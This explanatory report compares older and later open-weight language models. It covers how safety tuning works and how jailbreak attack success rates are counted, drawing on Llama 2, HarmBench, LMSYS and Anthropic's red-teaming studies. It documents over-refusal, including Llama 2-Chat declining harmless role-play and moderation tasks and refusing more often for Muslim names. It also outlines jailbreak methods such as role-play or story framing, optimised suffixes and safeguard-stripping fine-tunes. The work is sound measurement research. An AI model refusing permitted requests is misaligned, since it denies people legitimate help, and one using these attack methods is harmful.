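# Older and later open-weight language models: what safety tuning changed and how to measure the difference

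## Open-weight models, safety tuning and attack success rates

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, each a family of models released under one name, often in several sizes and generations. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through an app or a programming interface. Developers of both kinds of model now usually train them to refuse requests for help with crime, weapons or abuse, but most open-weight models released before mid-2023 had little or no such training.

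Researchers compare older models with later ones, and open models with closed ones, by attacking them and measuring the percentage of attacks that work, called the attack success rate. This rate is hard to interpret, partly because testers count in different ways and the models differ in much more than their safety training.

### How a base model becomes a chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights until it predicts that text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model. It has absorbed a lot of information but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. If someone types a question about locks, a base model may answer it or write three more questions about locks, because a web page could plausibly continue either way.

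Post-training, which is everything after pretraining, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write prompts and good answers, and the model learns to produce similar answers. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that they collected 27,540 such examples for Meta's Llama 2-Chat, the first widely used open model with extensive safety tuning.

Preference training comes next. Annotators see two answers to one prompt and mark the better one, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving every answer a score. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the basic form of the quantity to minimise is

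−log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows when the reward model has the order wrong. In reinforcement learning the chat model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer updates the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some developers leave out the reward model and train directly on the pairs.

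Safety tuning is the part of post-training meant to make a model decline harmful requests or handle them safely. It need not be a separate stage, and Meta did it throughout post-training. Annotators wrote prompts intended to draw out unsafe behaviour, along with safe answers to them, and Meta used both in supervised fine-tuning. For preference training, annotators compared several answers to a hostile prompt and picked the safest. Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness because the two aims can conflict. For example, detailed bomb-making instructions are helpful to the person who asks for them but unsafe to provide.

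Touvron and colleagues also used context distillation. They put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a hostile prompt, collected the safer answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the sentence. The paper shows how two versions of the model answered a request for a scam email asking for 10,000 dollars. The version from before the safety stage of reinforcement learning wrote the email, and the final version declined.

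A developer can run all the usual post-training steps with very few safety examples. The result may well be a fluent, helpful chat model that also helps people with harmful aims. So the word "chat" or "instruct" in a model's name is not evidence of safety tuning.

### Refusals, attacks and judges

Safety tuning can make a model refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. This is called over-refusal. Touvron and colleagues call it false refusal, and wrote 210 borderline prompts to measure it. One is a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Any measure of resistance to attack needs to be paired with a test for over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score but be useless.

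Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, by hand or by program, to measure or fix its weaknesses. The tester may simply ask for something harmful, but often uses a jailbreak, which is a prompt or conversation designed to get a harmful answer that the model would otherwise refuse, for instance by setting the request inside a role-play. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) separates the hazard, which is the harm at stake, from the attack, which is the method used to elicit it. The benchmark could therefore test each request in both plain and disguised form. Across eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones. A rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of request the testers sent.

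A judge must also classify each answer, for example as a refusal or as harmful. The judge may be a person, a simple program that looks for stock refusal phrases, or another language model with written criteria. Large tests nearly always use language models because it is impractical for people to read tens of thousands of answers. Two such models can agree on which answers are refusals but disagree on which are harmful.

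### Counting successes

The attack success rate, or ASR, is a fraction:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

A lower attack success rate indicates a safer model, but the rate is hard to interpret because, as Maple and colleagues found, published attack studies define success in at least three ways. Some researchers count an attack as successful when the model does not explicitly refuse, others when it makes a substantive attempt to answer, and others only when the answer serves the harmful purpose of the request.

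An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a tester sends ten jailbreak prompts to Model A and gets the ten responses below.

| Response | Number | Refusal? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and explains why | 4 | Yes | No |
| Misreads the disguised request and writes about something else | 2 | No | No |
| Gives general background that any encyclopedia contains | 2 | No | No |
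| Gives usable help with the harmful aim | 2 | No | Yes |

Six of Model A's ten responses are not refusals, so its non-refusal rate is 60%. Only two are harmful, so its harmful-response rate is 20%. If Model B refuses six of the same prompts and gives usable help with the other four, both of its rates are 40%. Model B therefore ranks as safer by non-refusal rate, even though it gives harmful answers twice as often as Model A.

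In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) attacked Google's first Gemma model with automatically evolved prompts and measured a non-refusal rate of 59.4% and a harmful-response rate of 21.3%. The first version of the paper used "attack success rate" for the non-refusal rate, but the second reserves the term for the harmful-response rate. Readers comparing the paper's attack success rates with another team's could therefore reach quite different conclusions depending on which version they used.

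Real answers also don't always fit the table neatly. Some open with an apology and then give the help anyway, and a judge that only matches stock phrases will count these as refusals. I would therefore treat the two rates as measures of different things and not use one in place of the other.

An attack success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Many studies count harmful goals instead of single tries. Testers send the same request many times and record a success if any answer is harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 tries at each request and its rival had a single scored answer. If one try has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 392 works is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, so a weak attack can look strong just because it was tried many times.

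Errors by the judge can distort a comparison even when researchers all count successes the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both produce harmful answers half the time. A judge that correctly classifies about 80% of each system's answers can still give an average ASR of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because it misses more harmful answers from the first and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the second.

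### Why release date is a poor guide

Here, "older" models are open-weight models from mid-2023 or before, and "later" models are those released afterwards, with the release of Llama 2-Chat as the dividing line. Touvron and colleagues wrote at the time that open models such as BLOOM, the first LLaMA and Falcon could match closed pretrained models like GPT-3, but could not replace products like ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose developers had tuned them heavily to human preferences.

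The date of a model is only a rough sign of how much safety tuning it has had. Meta released Llama 2 as both a base model and a chat model, with the same date and pretraining, but only the chat model had safety tuning. Other people also fine-tune published models specifically to disable their safeguards, which produces newer models that are less safe than the originals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of these modified open-weight text models exist.

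Documentation often does not show how well a model's safety tuning worked. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) note in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its R1 model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the published record how well any safety tuning of R1 worked, though the lack of reported evaluations does not prove that the model had little tuning.

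### Three meanings of "safety gap"

People use "safety gap" for three comparisons that call for different evidence.

| Comparison | What the tester sets side by side |
|---|---|
| Between release dates | An older open-weight model and a later one |
| Between open and closed | Downloaded weights and a developer's hosted product |
| With and without safeguards | One model before and after someone removes its safeguards |

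The comparison between release dates is the plainest of these, and it inherits all the trouble with dates.

A tester who compares a downloaded open model with a commercial product is often comparing one layer of protection with several. A bare model is the weights run alone, while a deployed system puts a model behind an interface with filters, monitoring and account rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system. Casper and colleagues describe how leading closed developers combine safety training with content classifiers and the enforcement of usage policies. A developer can publish a filter along with open weights, but anyone who runs the weights can switch it off. A lower ASR for the commercial product therefore need not mean that its underlying model is better at refusing.

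Dombrowski and colleagues reserve the term "safety gap" for the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as released and the same model with its safeguards stripped. They estimate those capabilities by multiplying the model's accuracy on questions that test hazardous knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. For example, a hypothetical model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and complies with 10% of the requests scores 0.06. If stripping the safeguards raises compliance to 90% without changing its accuracy, the score rises to 0.54, so the gap is 0.48. A model that refuses almost everything at release can therefore have both a low ASR and a very wide safety gap, because its refusals were holding back most of its dangerous capability.

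Maple and colleagues use "Resilience Gap" for a different measure, the drop in one system's share of safe answers when testers switch from plain requests to jailbreaks.

### The attribution problem

Safety tuning may explain why a later model has a lower attack success rate than an older one, but size, pretraining data, chance in training and external filters can each lower the rate too. In the tests by Maple and colleagues, the three models with at most 31 billion parameters lost about 21 percentage points of safety under attack on average, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Eight models are too few to establish a rule about size. Pretraining data matters because a model can hardly pass on what it never learned, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists curating training data among the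 ways to make open-weight models safer. Chance plays a part because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, which are fixed by a number called the seed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave each of 75 small base models the same safety training twice, with different seeds. The resulting 150 models still differed in how often jailbreaks succeeded, and the team traced 49% of that variance to the pretraining data, 32% to the particular pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed, with wide margins of error on all three. A filter can block a harmful exchange without any change to the weights. Any of these factors is a confound if it differs between two models along with the factor being studied, and developers seldom change one thing at a time. Between the first and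 fourth generations of Gemma, the models that Mitra tested grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters and gained the ability to process images, and the training recipe may have changed too. Without access to the training details, Mitra could not tell which change had affected the attack success rate.

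## Llama 2-Chat and the open chat models of 2023

In the spring of 2023, small research groups found they could turn a base model into a decent chat model for a few hundred dollars. They trained it on answers from OpenAI's models and did little work on safety. Meta released Llama 2-Chat that July after a much longer and more expensive process. Llama 2-Chat is useful for studying the attribution problem because Meta also published the base model and described the tuning in detail.

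### Chat models with little safety work

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made Alpaca at Stanford. They had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 instructions and answers from 175 examples written by people, then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA on the result. The data cost less than 500 dollars and the training less than 100. When the five student authors compared the two models' answers blind, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The team wrote that they had "not designed adequate safety measures" and that Alpaca was not ready for general use. They put a content filter on their public demo but later took the demo down because of hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies.

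Vicuna followed about two weeks later. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a team from several universities fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared on a website. The team removed some inappropriate samples but acknowledged that it had not optimised the model enough to guarantee safety. LMSYS filtered what users could type into its demo, but anyone who downloaded the weights could use the model without the filter. Vicuna may still have learned to refuse some requests, since the shared conversations probably included some of ChatGPT's refusals.

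Two other open model families, MosaicML's MPT and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon, used their own base models rather than LLaMA. Both included versions tuned to follow instructions, and Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with these versions and with Vicuna.

### How Meta tuned Llama 2-Chat

Meta chose not to filter toxic text aggressively out of the pretraining data. Touvron and colleagues write that this would make the base model more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and that models trained on less filtered data needed fewer examples in safety tuning. They warn that nobody should deploy the base models without significant safety tuning.

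For supervised fine-tuning, annotators wrote hostile prompts covering crime, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified advice on subjects like medicine and law. They also varied the style of attack, using role-play, false premises, misspellings and languages other than English. A good answer dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risks and then gave further information if possible. Meta stopped after a few thousand examples because the model's safe answers were often already more detailed than the annotators'.

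Annotators who compared answers for the safety reward model marked which answer they preferred and whether each one was safe. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of the training pairs. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. It also added a term to the training objective for distinguishing safe answers from unsafe ones, which raised the share of unsafe answers the reward model identified from 73.0% to 90.4%.

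With one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, Meta needed a rule for choosing between their scores. For an answer g to a prompt p, the rule was

R(g | p) = R_safety(g | p), if Meta had tagged p as risky or if R_safety(g | p) < 0.15

R(g | p) = R_helpfulness(g | p), otherwise

Training therefore rewarded an answer to an ordinary request for being helpful, unless the answer itself looked unsafe. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. Meta also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model drifted too far from its starting point, partly to stop it from finding answers that scored well but that people would dislike.

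Meta used reinforcement learning to produce five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat. For the first four, the 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned on the one that the reward model scored highest. Meta also fine-tuned the smaller models on answers from the 70-billion-parameter model, so the different sizes of Llama 2-Chat are not independent trials of Meta's method. For the fifth version, Meta added proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that updates the model continually as it generates new answers.

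Context distillation trains the model to answer as if a safety instruction came before the prompt. It improved bad answers but made some good ones vague, and it could make the model refuse harmless requests. Meta therefore applied it only to hostile prompts, and kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original.

More than 350 people took part in red teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. They found, for example, that early versions that refused a plain request would often comply when asked for the same thing as a song or story. Meta used the results of each round in further training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of prompts that drew out a violation fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour over several rounds. Meta did not release the 34-billion-parameter model with the others because it had not had time to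 red-team it sufficiently.

### What happened when Meta added safety data

Touvron and colleagues also ran an experiment that nearly isolates the effect of safety data. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. The six resulting variants of one pretrained model differed only in the amount of safety data and, slightly, in total training data.

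As the share of safety data rose, the average safety score improved and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. One test prompt asked for "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The variants with the least safety data wrote insults, the 25% variant declined to be offensive but offered gentler jokes, and the 50% variant refused altogether.

The experiment's main weakness is that Meta scored the answers with its own reward models. A model can raise such a score by learning to produce what the reward model scores highly, even if its answers are no better. Meta compared the reward models' scores with ratings from three annotators and found that they generally agreed, so the improvement is probably not entirely an artefact.

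False refusals rose with the amount of safety data. On ordinary helpfulness prompts they never exceeded about 0.05%, but on the 210 borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless, they rose from 15% to 27%. In one example, the user told the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice after work. The variant trained with all the safety data declined, on the grounds that such opinions were not appropriate in a professional setting. Failures like this can have little effect on an average helpfulness score because most prompts are not borderline.

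### Meta's comparison with other models

For its main safety evaluation, Meta collected 1,351 single hostile prompts and 623 longer conversations. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a severe safety violation and a 2 meant a mild or moderate one. Ratings from 3 to 5 meant no violation, with higher ratings for more helpful answers. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three raters gave it a 1 or 2.

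Touvron and colleagues chart the violation percentages and report that Llama 2-Chat's were comparable to or lower than those of the other models. ChatGPT and Falcon had the next lowest, followed by MPT and Vicuna.

Falcon did surprisingly well for a model without a comparable safety pipeline. Its violation percentage was similar to that of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, but its average rating was much lower. Falcon usually wrote only a sentence or two, which gave it little room to say anything unsafe but also made it less helpful, so many of its answers got a 3. The paper gives the figures 3.88 and 4.45 for this comparison but doesn't make clear whether they are violation percentages or average ratings.

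Two models can have the same violation rate but very different average ratings. Suppose each model gets a 2 on four answers out of 100. If the first gets a 3 on the remaining 96 and the second gets a 5, both have a violation rate of 4%, but their average ratings are 2.96 and 4.88. Falcon also did much worse in longer conversations, possibly because its fine-tuning data contained none.

Meta had an advantage in this test because it wrote both the prompts, using the same risk categories it had used in training, and the standards for judging the answers. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that these standards were probably biased towards Llama 2-Chat.

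The system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, may matter even more. In its human evaluations, Meta gave Llama 2-Chat a system prompt that told it to be safe and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. It gave the same prompt to ChatGPT and Falcon, which had none of their own. MPT and Vicuna got their developers' prompts, which asked for helpful answers and did not mention safety. If the safety test used these settings, as the paper's appendix suggests, MPT and Vicuna, the two models with the most violations, had not been told to be safe. In a separate comparison of helpfulness, Llama 2-Chat's win rate against ChatGPT rose from 36% to 44% when Meta removed ChatGPT's system prompt.

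The ranking therefore supports the claim that Llama 2-Chat, as Meta set it up, broke Meta's rules less often than Vicuna and MPT, but it does not show how much of the difference came from safety tuning.

### The same models before and after tuning

Comparing one model before and after tuning avoids many of these problems. Meta ran two automatic tests on both the base and tuned models. ToxiGen prompts the model with statements about 13 minority groups, and a classifier measures how often the model's continuations are toxic. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and the score is the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative.

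| Model | Toxic, base | Toxic, tuned | Truthful and informative, base | Truthful and informative, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.25% | 0.00% | 33.29% | 57.04% |
| Llama 2 13B | 26.10% | 0.00% | 41.86% | 62.18% |
| Llama 2 34B | 21.19% | 0.02% | 43.45% | 67.20% |
| Llama 2 70B | 24.60% | 0.01% | 50.18% | 64.14% |
| Falcon 7B | 14.53% | 7.89% | 25.95% | 28.03% |
| MPT 7B | 22.32% | 16.33% | 29.13% | 29.99% |

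The models in each Llama 2 row have the same size and pretraining data, so neither can explain the drop in toxicity. In the Falcon and MPT rows, ordinary instruction tuning reduced toxicity by only six or seven percentage points, so Meta's post-training clearly did something that theirs did not.

The newer base models were not consistently less toxic than the older ones. The largest first-generation LLaMA produced toxic text 21.77% of the time, and the largest Llama 2 base model 24.60%. Nearly all of the improvement from the first LLaMA to Llama 2-Chat came after pretraining, though someone who compared only those two might credit it to the new generation of models.

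These figures reflect all of post-training, which included a great deal of helpfulness data, so the experiment that varied the amount of safety data is better evidence of what safety tuning did. ToxiGen is also a narrow test, since a model could avoid every slur and still explain how to commit fraud.

### Six models and the same fifty jailbreaks

A few months later, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published an outside test in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, which also released a million conversations that people had held with 25 models on a public website. They picked five jailbreak attempts from the conversations with each of ten models and ran all fifty on six models. They counted an attack as successful if OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the response.

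| Model | Weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | Open | 16% |
| Claude 2 | Closed | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 34% |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 34% |
| Vicuna 13B, version 1.5 | Open | 66% |
| Alpaca 13B | Open | 74% |

The team included several of Vicuna's developers, so it had no obvious reason to flatter Llama 2-Chat at Vicuna's expense.

The comparison between Llama 2-Chat and Vicuna is the most informative one in the table. Vicuna 1.5 was built on Llama 2, and both models had 13 billion parameters, so the gap of 50 percentage points must come mostly from what happened after pretraining. Fifty conversations is a small sample, but the gap is too wide to be luck. If the conversations were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 8% to 29% for Llama 2-Chat and from 52% to 78% for Vicuna. Llama 2-Chat's lead over Claude 2, by contrast, is a single conversation.

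The filter is a limited measure of harm because its categories were sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm, so it could miss a calm and useful answer about fraud. Zheng and colleagues also found many harmful conversations that it missed.

The figures for the whole collection are easy to confuse with those from the fifty-jailbreak test. Llama 2-Chat 13B gave flagged responses in 53 of its 831 conversations with flagged user messages, or about 6%, compared with about 85% for Vicuna 13B and 69% for Alpaca 13B. By this measure Vicuna did worse than Alpaca, but it did better on the fifty jailbreaks. The fifty-jailbreak test is a fairer comparison because it used the same prompts for every model, while the conversations in the collection came from different people sending different prompts to each one.

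*Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT* (Nadeau, Kroutikov and colleagues, 2024) also provides some evidence against Meta's finding that Llama 2-Chat held up especially well in longer conversations. Models had to translate or correct sentences, and to refuse if the text was toxic. In a longer version, the user wrongly complained about a correct answer and asked again. Llama 2-Chat's score fell from 0.27 to 0.05 on translation and from 0.54 to 0.09 on grammar. Mistral's small open model, whose developer said it had no moderation mechanism, went from 0.26 to 0.19 on translation and from 0.34 to 0.36 on grammar. The scoring penalised answers that did not use the expected wording, so some of Llama 2-Chat's drop may be a failure to follow the format. Even so, a model that can resist a hostile conversation may still give in when a user insists that it made a mistake.

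### Refusals of harmless requests

Touvron and colleagues admitted that "in some instances, our safety tuning goes too far." Outside researchers soon found examples. When Zheng and colleagues asked models to classify potentially harmful messages, as a content moderator would, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat refused nearly every time and scored zero. Vicuna of the same size scored 0.35 out of 1. Some later indexes combine refusal and helpfulness in one score, so failures like this lower a model's result.

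Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, studied who is harmed by these refusals. They wrote harmless sentences for the models to complete, based on the stereotypes behind ToxiGen's hateful prompts. One, for example, was about a person getting on a plane. They then changed only the person's name. They labelled all 21,504 completions by hand, with two people on each and a third to settle disagreements.

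| Response | LLaMA 7B | Llama 2-Chat 7B | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Llama 2-Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answer | 91% | 74% | 75% | 55% |
| Refusal | 0% | 19% | 17% | 35% |
| Refusal with a harmful explanation | 0% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Harmful answer | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The remaining responses were partial or nonsensical. The comparison with the first LLaMA is rough because it is a base model and continued the sentence, whereas the chat models were instructed to fill in a blank. A base model would hardly ever refuse such a task.

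The comparison between names is much cleaner because only the name changed. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat refused 22% of prompts with Muslim names and 2% of those with White American names. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 40% and 26%. When a sentence said that Mohammed had signed up his children for something, the largest model apologised and said it could not suggest activities that might promote violence, but it suggested an art class when the name was John.

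Chehbouni and colleagues used only a few names for each group, and results varied between names within a group, so the exact percentages may not hold for other names. But safety tuning had not removed the association between Muslims and violence. They also trained the same kind of toxicity classifier that Meta had used and ran it on all the completions. It classified none as toxic, because even the refusals that repeated a stereotype were polite.

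## Model size against safety training: Anthropic's 2022 grid and HarmBench

Meta's experiment with safety data used a single pretrained model, so it could not show whether the same training does more for a large model than for a small one. To study this, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had applied several safety methods to models of three sizes in 2022. In 2024 another team attacked a large collection of released models and concluded that size was unrelated to robustness (resistance to attack).

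### Anthropic's twelve models

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, started from Anthropic's own base models, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. They made four types of assistant at each size:

- The plain model saw one example conversation, which established the format and did nothing for safety.
- The prompted model saw 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
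- For rejection sampling, the prompted model wrote 16 answers, and a preference model chose the two it scored as least harmful.
- For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the team trained the prompted model to write answers that the preference model scored highly.

The team recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and randomly assigned them to models without telling them which one. The crowdworkers held open-ended conversations and tried to get the assistant to behave badly. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, and the team trained the preference model on these choices. Of the 38,961 attacks, 17,739 were on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model, because its conversations supplied the preference model's training data.

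Ganguli and colleagues measured success in two ways. The attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation, and the preference model scored every answer for harmlessness. The team kept the lowest harmlessness score in each conversation, so one very harmful answer made the whole conversation count as harmful.

The harmlessness score showed the RLHF models becoming harder to attack as they grew, and no trend for the other three types. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type. The well-known finding that RLHF models get safer with size therefore depends only on the harmlessness score, which RLHF explicitly trains a model to raise. As with Meta's reward models, some of the improvement may come from larger models being better at raising the score without being safer.

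The attackers' ratings are also imperfect because people disagreed about what counted as success. Three reviewers reread 500 attacks on each of two models. Agreement between them and the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the ratings to success or failure. Ratings this noisy could hide a modest effect of model size.

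About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, and some were much better at it than others. To check that this had not distorted the results, the team fitted a statistical model of the form

score = attacker + size + type + (size × type) + harmfulness of the plan + recruitment platform + error

The attacker term gives each attacker a separate baseline, and the size × type term lets the effect of size differ by assistant type. The main results held.

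Rejection sampling made models the hardest to attack overall, though Ganguli and colleagues thought these models were often harmless because they were evasive. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, even though prompting had reduced toxicity in Anthropic's earlier tests. Those tests used fixed prompts, whereas a human attacker can change tactics when one fails. The crowdworkers also missed an attack that Anthropic's staff found in informal testing. The RLHF model would produce offensive material when asked to play a malicious character, but the published data contain no examples of this attack.

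### What a grid can show

Suppose a tester has only two released models. The older one is small and has no safety tuning, and 60% of attacks on it succeed. The later one is large and safety-tuned, and 20% of attacks on it succeed. The difference between these invented figures has at least three possible explanations.

| Explanation | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Large, untuned | Large, tuned |
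|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only size matters | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Only tuning matters | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Tuning works only on large models | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The first and last columns are the same in every row, and they are all the tester has. Adding more released models does not help much if the large ones are nearly always the tuned ones. A crossed grid, in which every size gets every treatment, fills in the middle columns. The tester can then calculate how much more tuning does for the large model than for the small one:

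(large untuned − large tuned) − (small untuned − small tuned)

This quantity, which statisticians call an interaction, is zero in the first two rows and 40 percentage points in the third. On the harmlessness score, Anthropic's grid looks most like the third row.

However, the team also used a larger preference model for each larger assistant. The 52-billion-parameter RLHF model was trained with a 52-billion-parameter preference model, and the smallest with a 2.7-billion-parameter one. The benefit could have come from the better preference model. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that the pairing was arbitrary. Training a small assistant with the largest preference model would have separated the effect of assistant size from that of the preference model.

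### HarmBench

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* because published attack studies were hard to compare. They found at least nine different test procedures in earlier work. Changing only the maximum length of the model's answers shifted the measured attack success rate by up to 30%.

HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text and 110 involving images. An attack method writes prompts for each behaviour, the target model answers up to a fixed maximum length, and a judge decides whether the attack worked. The target always picks its most probable next word or word fragment, so the same prompt gives the same answer. HarmBench tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences.

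The judge was a version of Llama 2-Chat that the team had fine-tuned for the job. It agreed with human labels 93% of the time, compared with 70% for a program that looked for stock refusal phrases. It counted an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the resulting code had errors. Without this rule, a small model could look safer than a large one just because it was less capable. Copyrighted text was the exception, since the model had to reproduce it for the attack to count. These attacks worked more often on the largest models, probably because smaller ones could not recall the text.

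Six model families came in more than one size. The table gives attack success rates for four of them on HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours, which exclude copyright. The last column covers attacks in which another language model repeatedly rewrote the request.

| Model | Plain request | Human-written jailbreaks | Attacker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15.0% |
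| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5% | 47.5% | 65.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 13.5% | 46.9% | 59.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 41.0% | 51.9% | 69.5% |
| Orca 2 13B | 44.0% | 54.1% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 28.4% | 58.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 31.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 42.2% | 54.5% |

Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within model families, but large differences in robustness between families. They concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

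The evidence about size is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Only Llama 2 and Qwen had models of around 70 billion parameters. The other four families had two sizes each, 7 and 13 billion, and a twofold difference is a weak test. The rates were also not always stable across sizes. For Baichuan 2, a Chinese family not in the table, the attacker model's success rate rose from 38% at 7 billion parameters to 66% at 13 billion.

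The evidence about training is much better. The 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat, Vicuna and Orca 2 were all fine-tuned from the same Llama 2 base model, so they share size and pretraining. Human-written jailbreaks worked 0.6% of the time on Llama 2-Chat, 46.9% on Vicuna and 54.1% on Orca 2, whose developers did not explicitly consider safety in fine-tuning. The results of the fifty-jailbreak test by Zheng and colleagues were in the same direction, but that test used far fewer prompts.

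Mazeika and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the developer attacks a model during training and teaches it to refuse the attacks that work. They compared the result with Zephyr, a model of the same size built from the same base model, which its developers had tuned for helpfulness but not to avoid harm. The attack used in training, which adds an optimised string of characters to a request, succeeded 90.5% of the time on Zephyr and never on the adversarially trained model. The success rate of human-written jailbreaks fell from 83% to 5%, but the attacker model's fell only from 70% to 57.5%. Safety training therefore had a very large effect at a fixed model size, though the effect varied by type of attack.

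### Do the two studies conflict?

HarmBench and Anthropic's study disagree less than Mazeika and colleagues implied by presenting their result as a correction. HarmBench's success rate is more comparable to the attackers' ratings in Anthropic's study than to the harmlessness score, and those ratings also showed no clear trend with model size.

Anthropic's study also covered a much wider range of model sizes than most of the HarmBench families, with its largest model 19 times the size of its smallest. Its attackers were people who could adapt over several turns, while HarmBench used automated attacks and fixed templates. The attacker's ability can affect the trend. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models and found that success fell sharply once the target was more capable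 than the attacker.

Differences in training may also explain why size mattered for Anthropic's RLHF models but not for Llama 2-Chat. The smaller Llama 2-Chat models learned partly from the largest one's answers, which could have evened out differences between sizes. Anthropic's small RLHF models had only a small preference model to learn from. This is a guess, since nobody has trained the Llama 2 models both ways.

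Recent studies of released models have not settled the matter. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal and compliance vary less within families than between them, but its statistical tests were inconclusive because there were so few generations per family. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that size had no consistent effect and that larger models were more vulnerable in most open families.

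*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) found the opposite. Jailbreaks succeeded in 70.8% of attempts against the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 51.2% against the 7-billion-parameter version and 12.6% against the 72-billion-parameter one. But Pal ran the small models locally in compressed form, reached the large ones through an online service, and used different generation settings, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of these differences. Jailbreaks also succeeded in only 25.4% of attempts against Phi-3.5-mini, a much lower rate than for other small models of similar size.

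*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two ways of training on preference pairs, each applied to Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the effect of size can be separated from that of training. With the standard method, larger models were less safe. A method that introduced the examples in stages kept the attack success rate between 8% and 12% at every size. On harmful prompts unlike those in training, the staged method's advantage grew from 1.6 percentage points at the smallest size to 29 at the largest. Each combination had only one training run, so chance may account for part of the pattern. Still, whether larger models are safer seems to depend on the training method.

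### Larger models learn more from each attack

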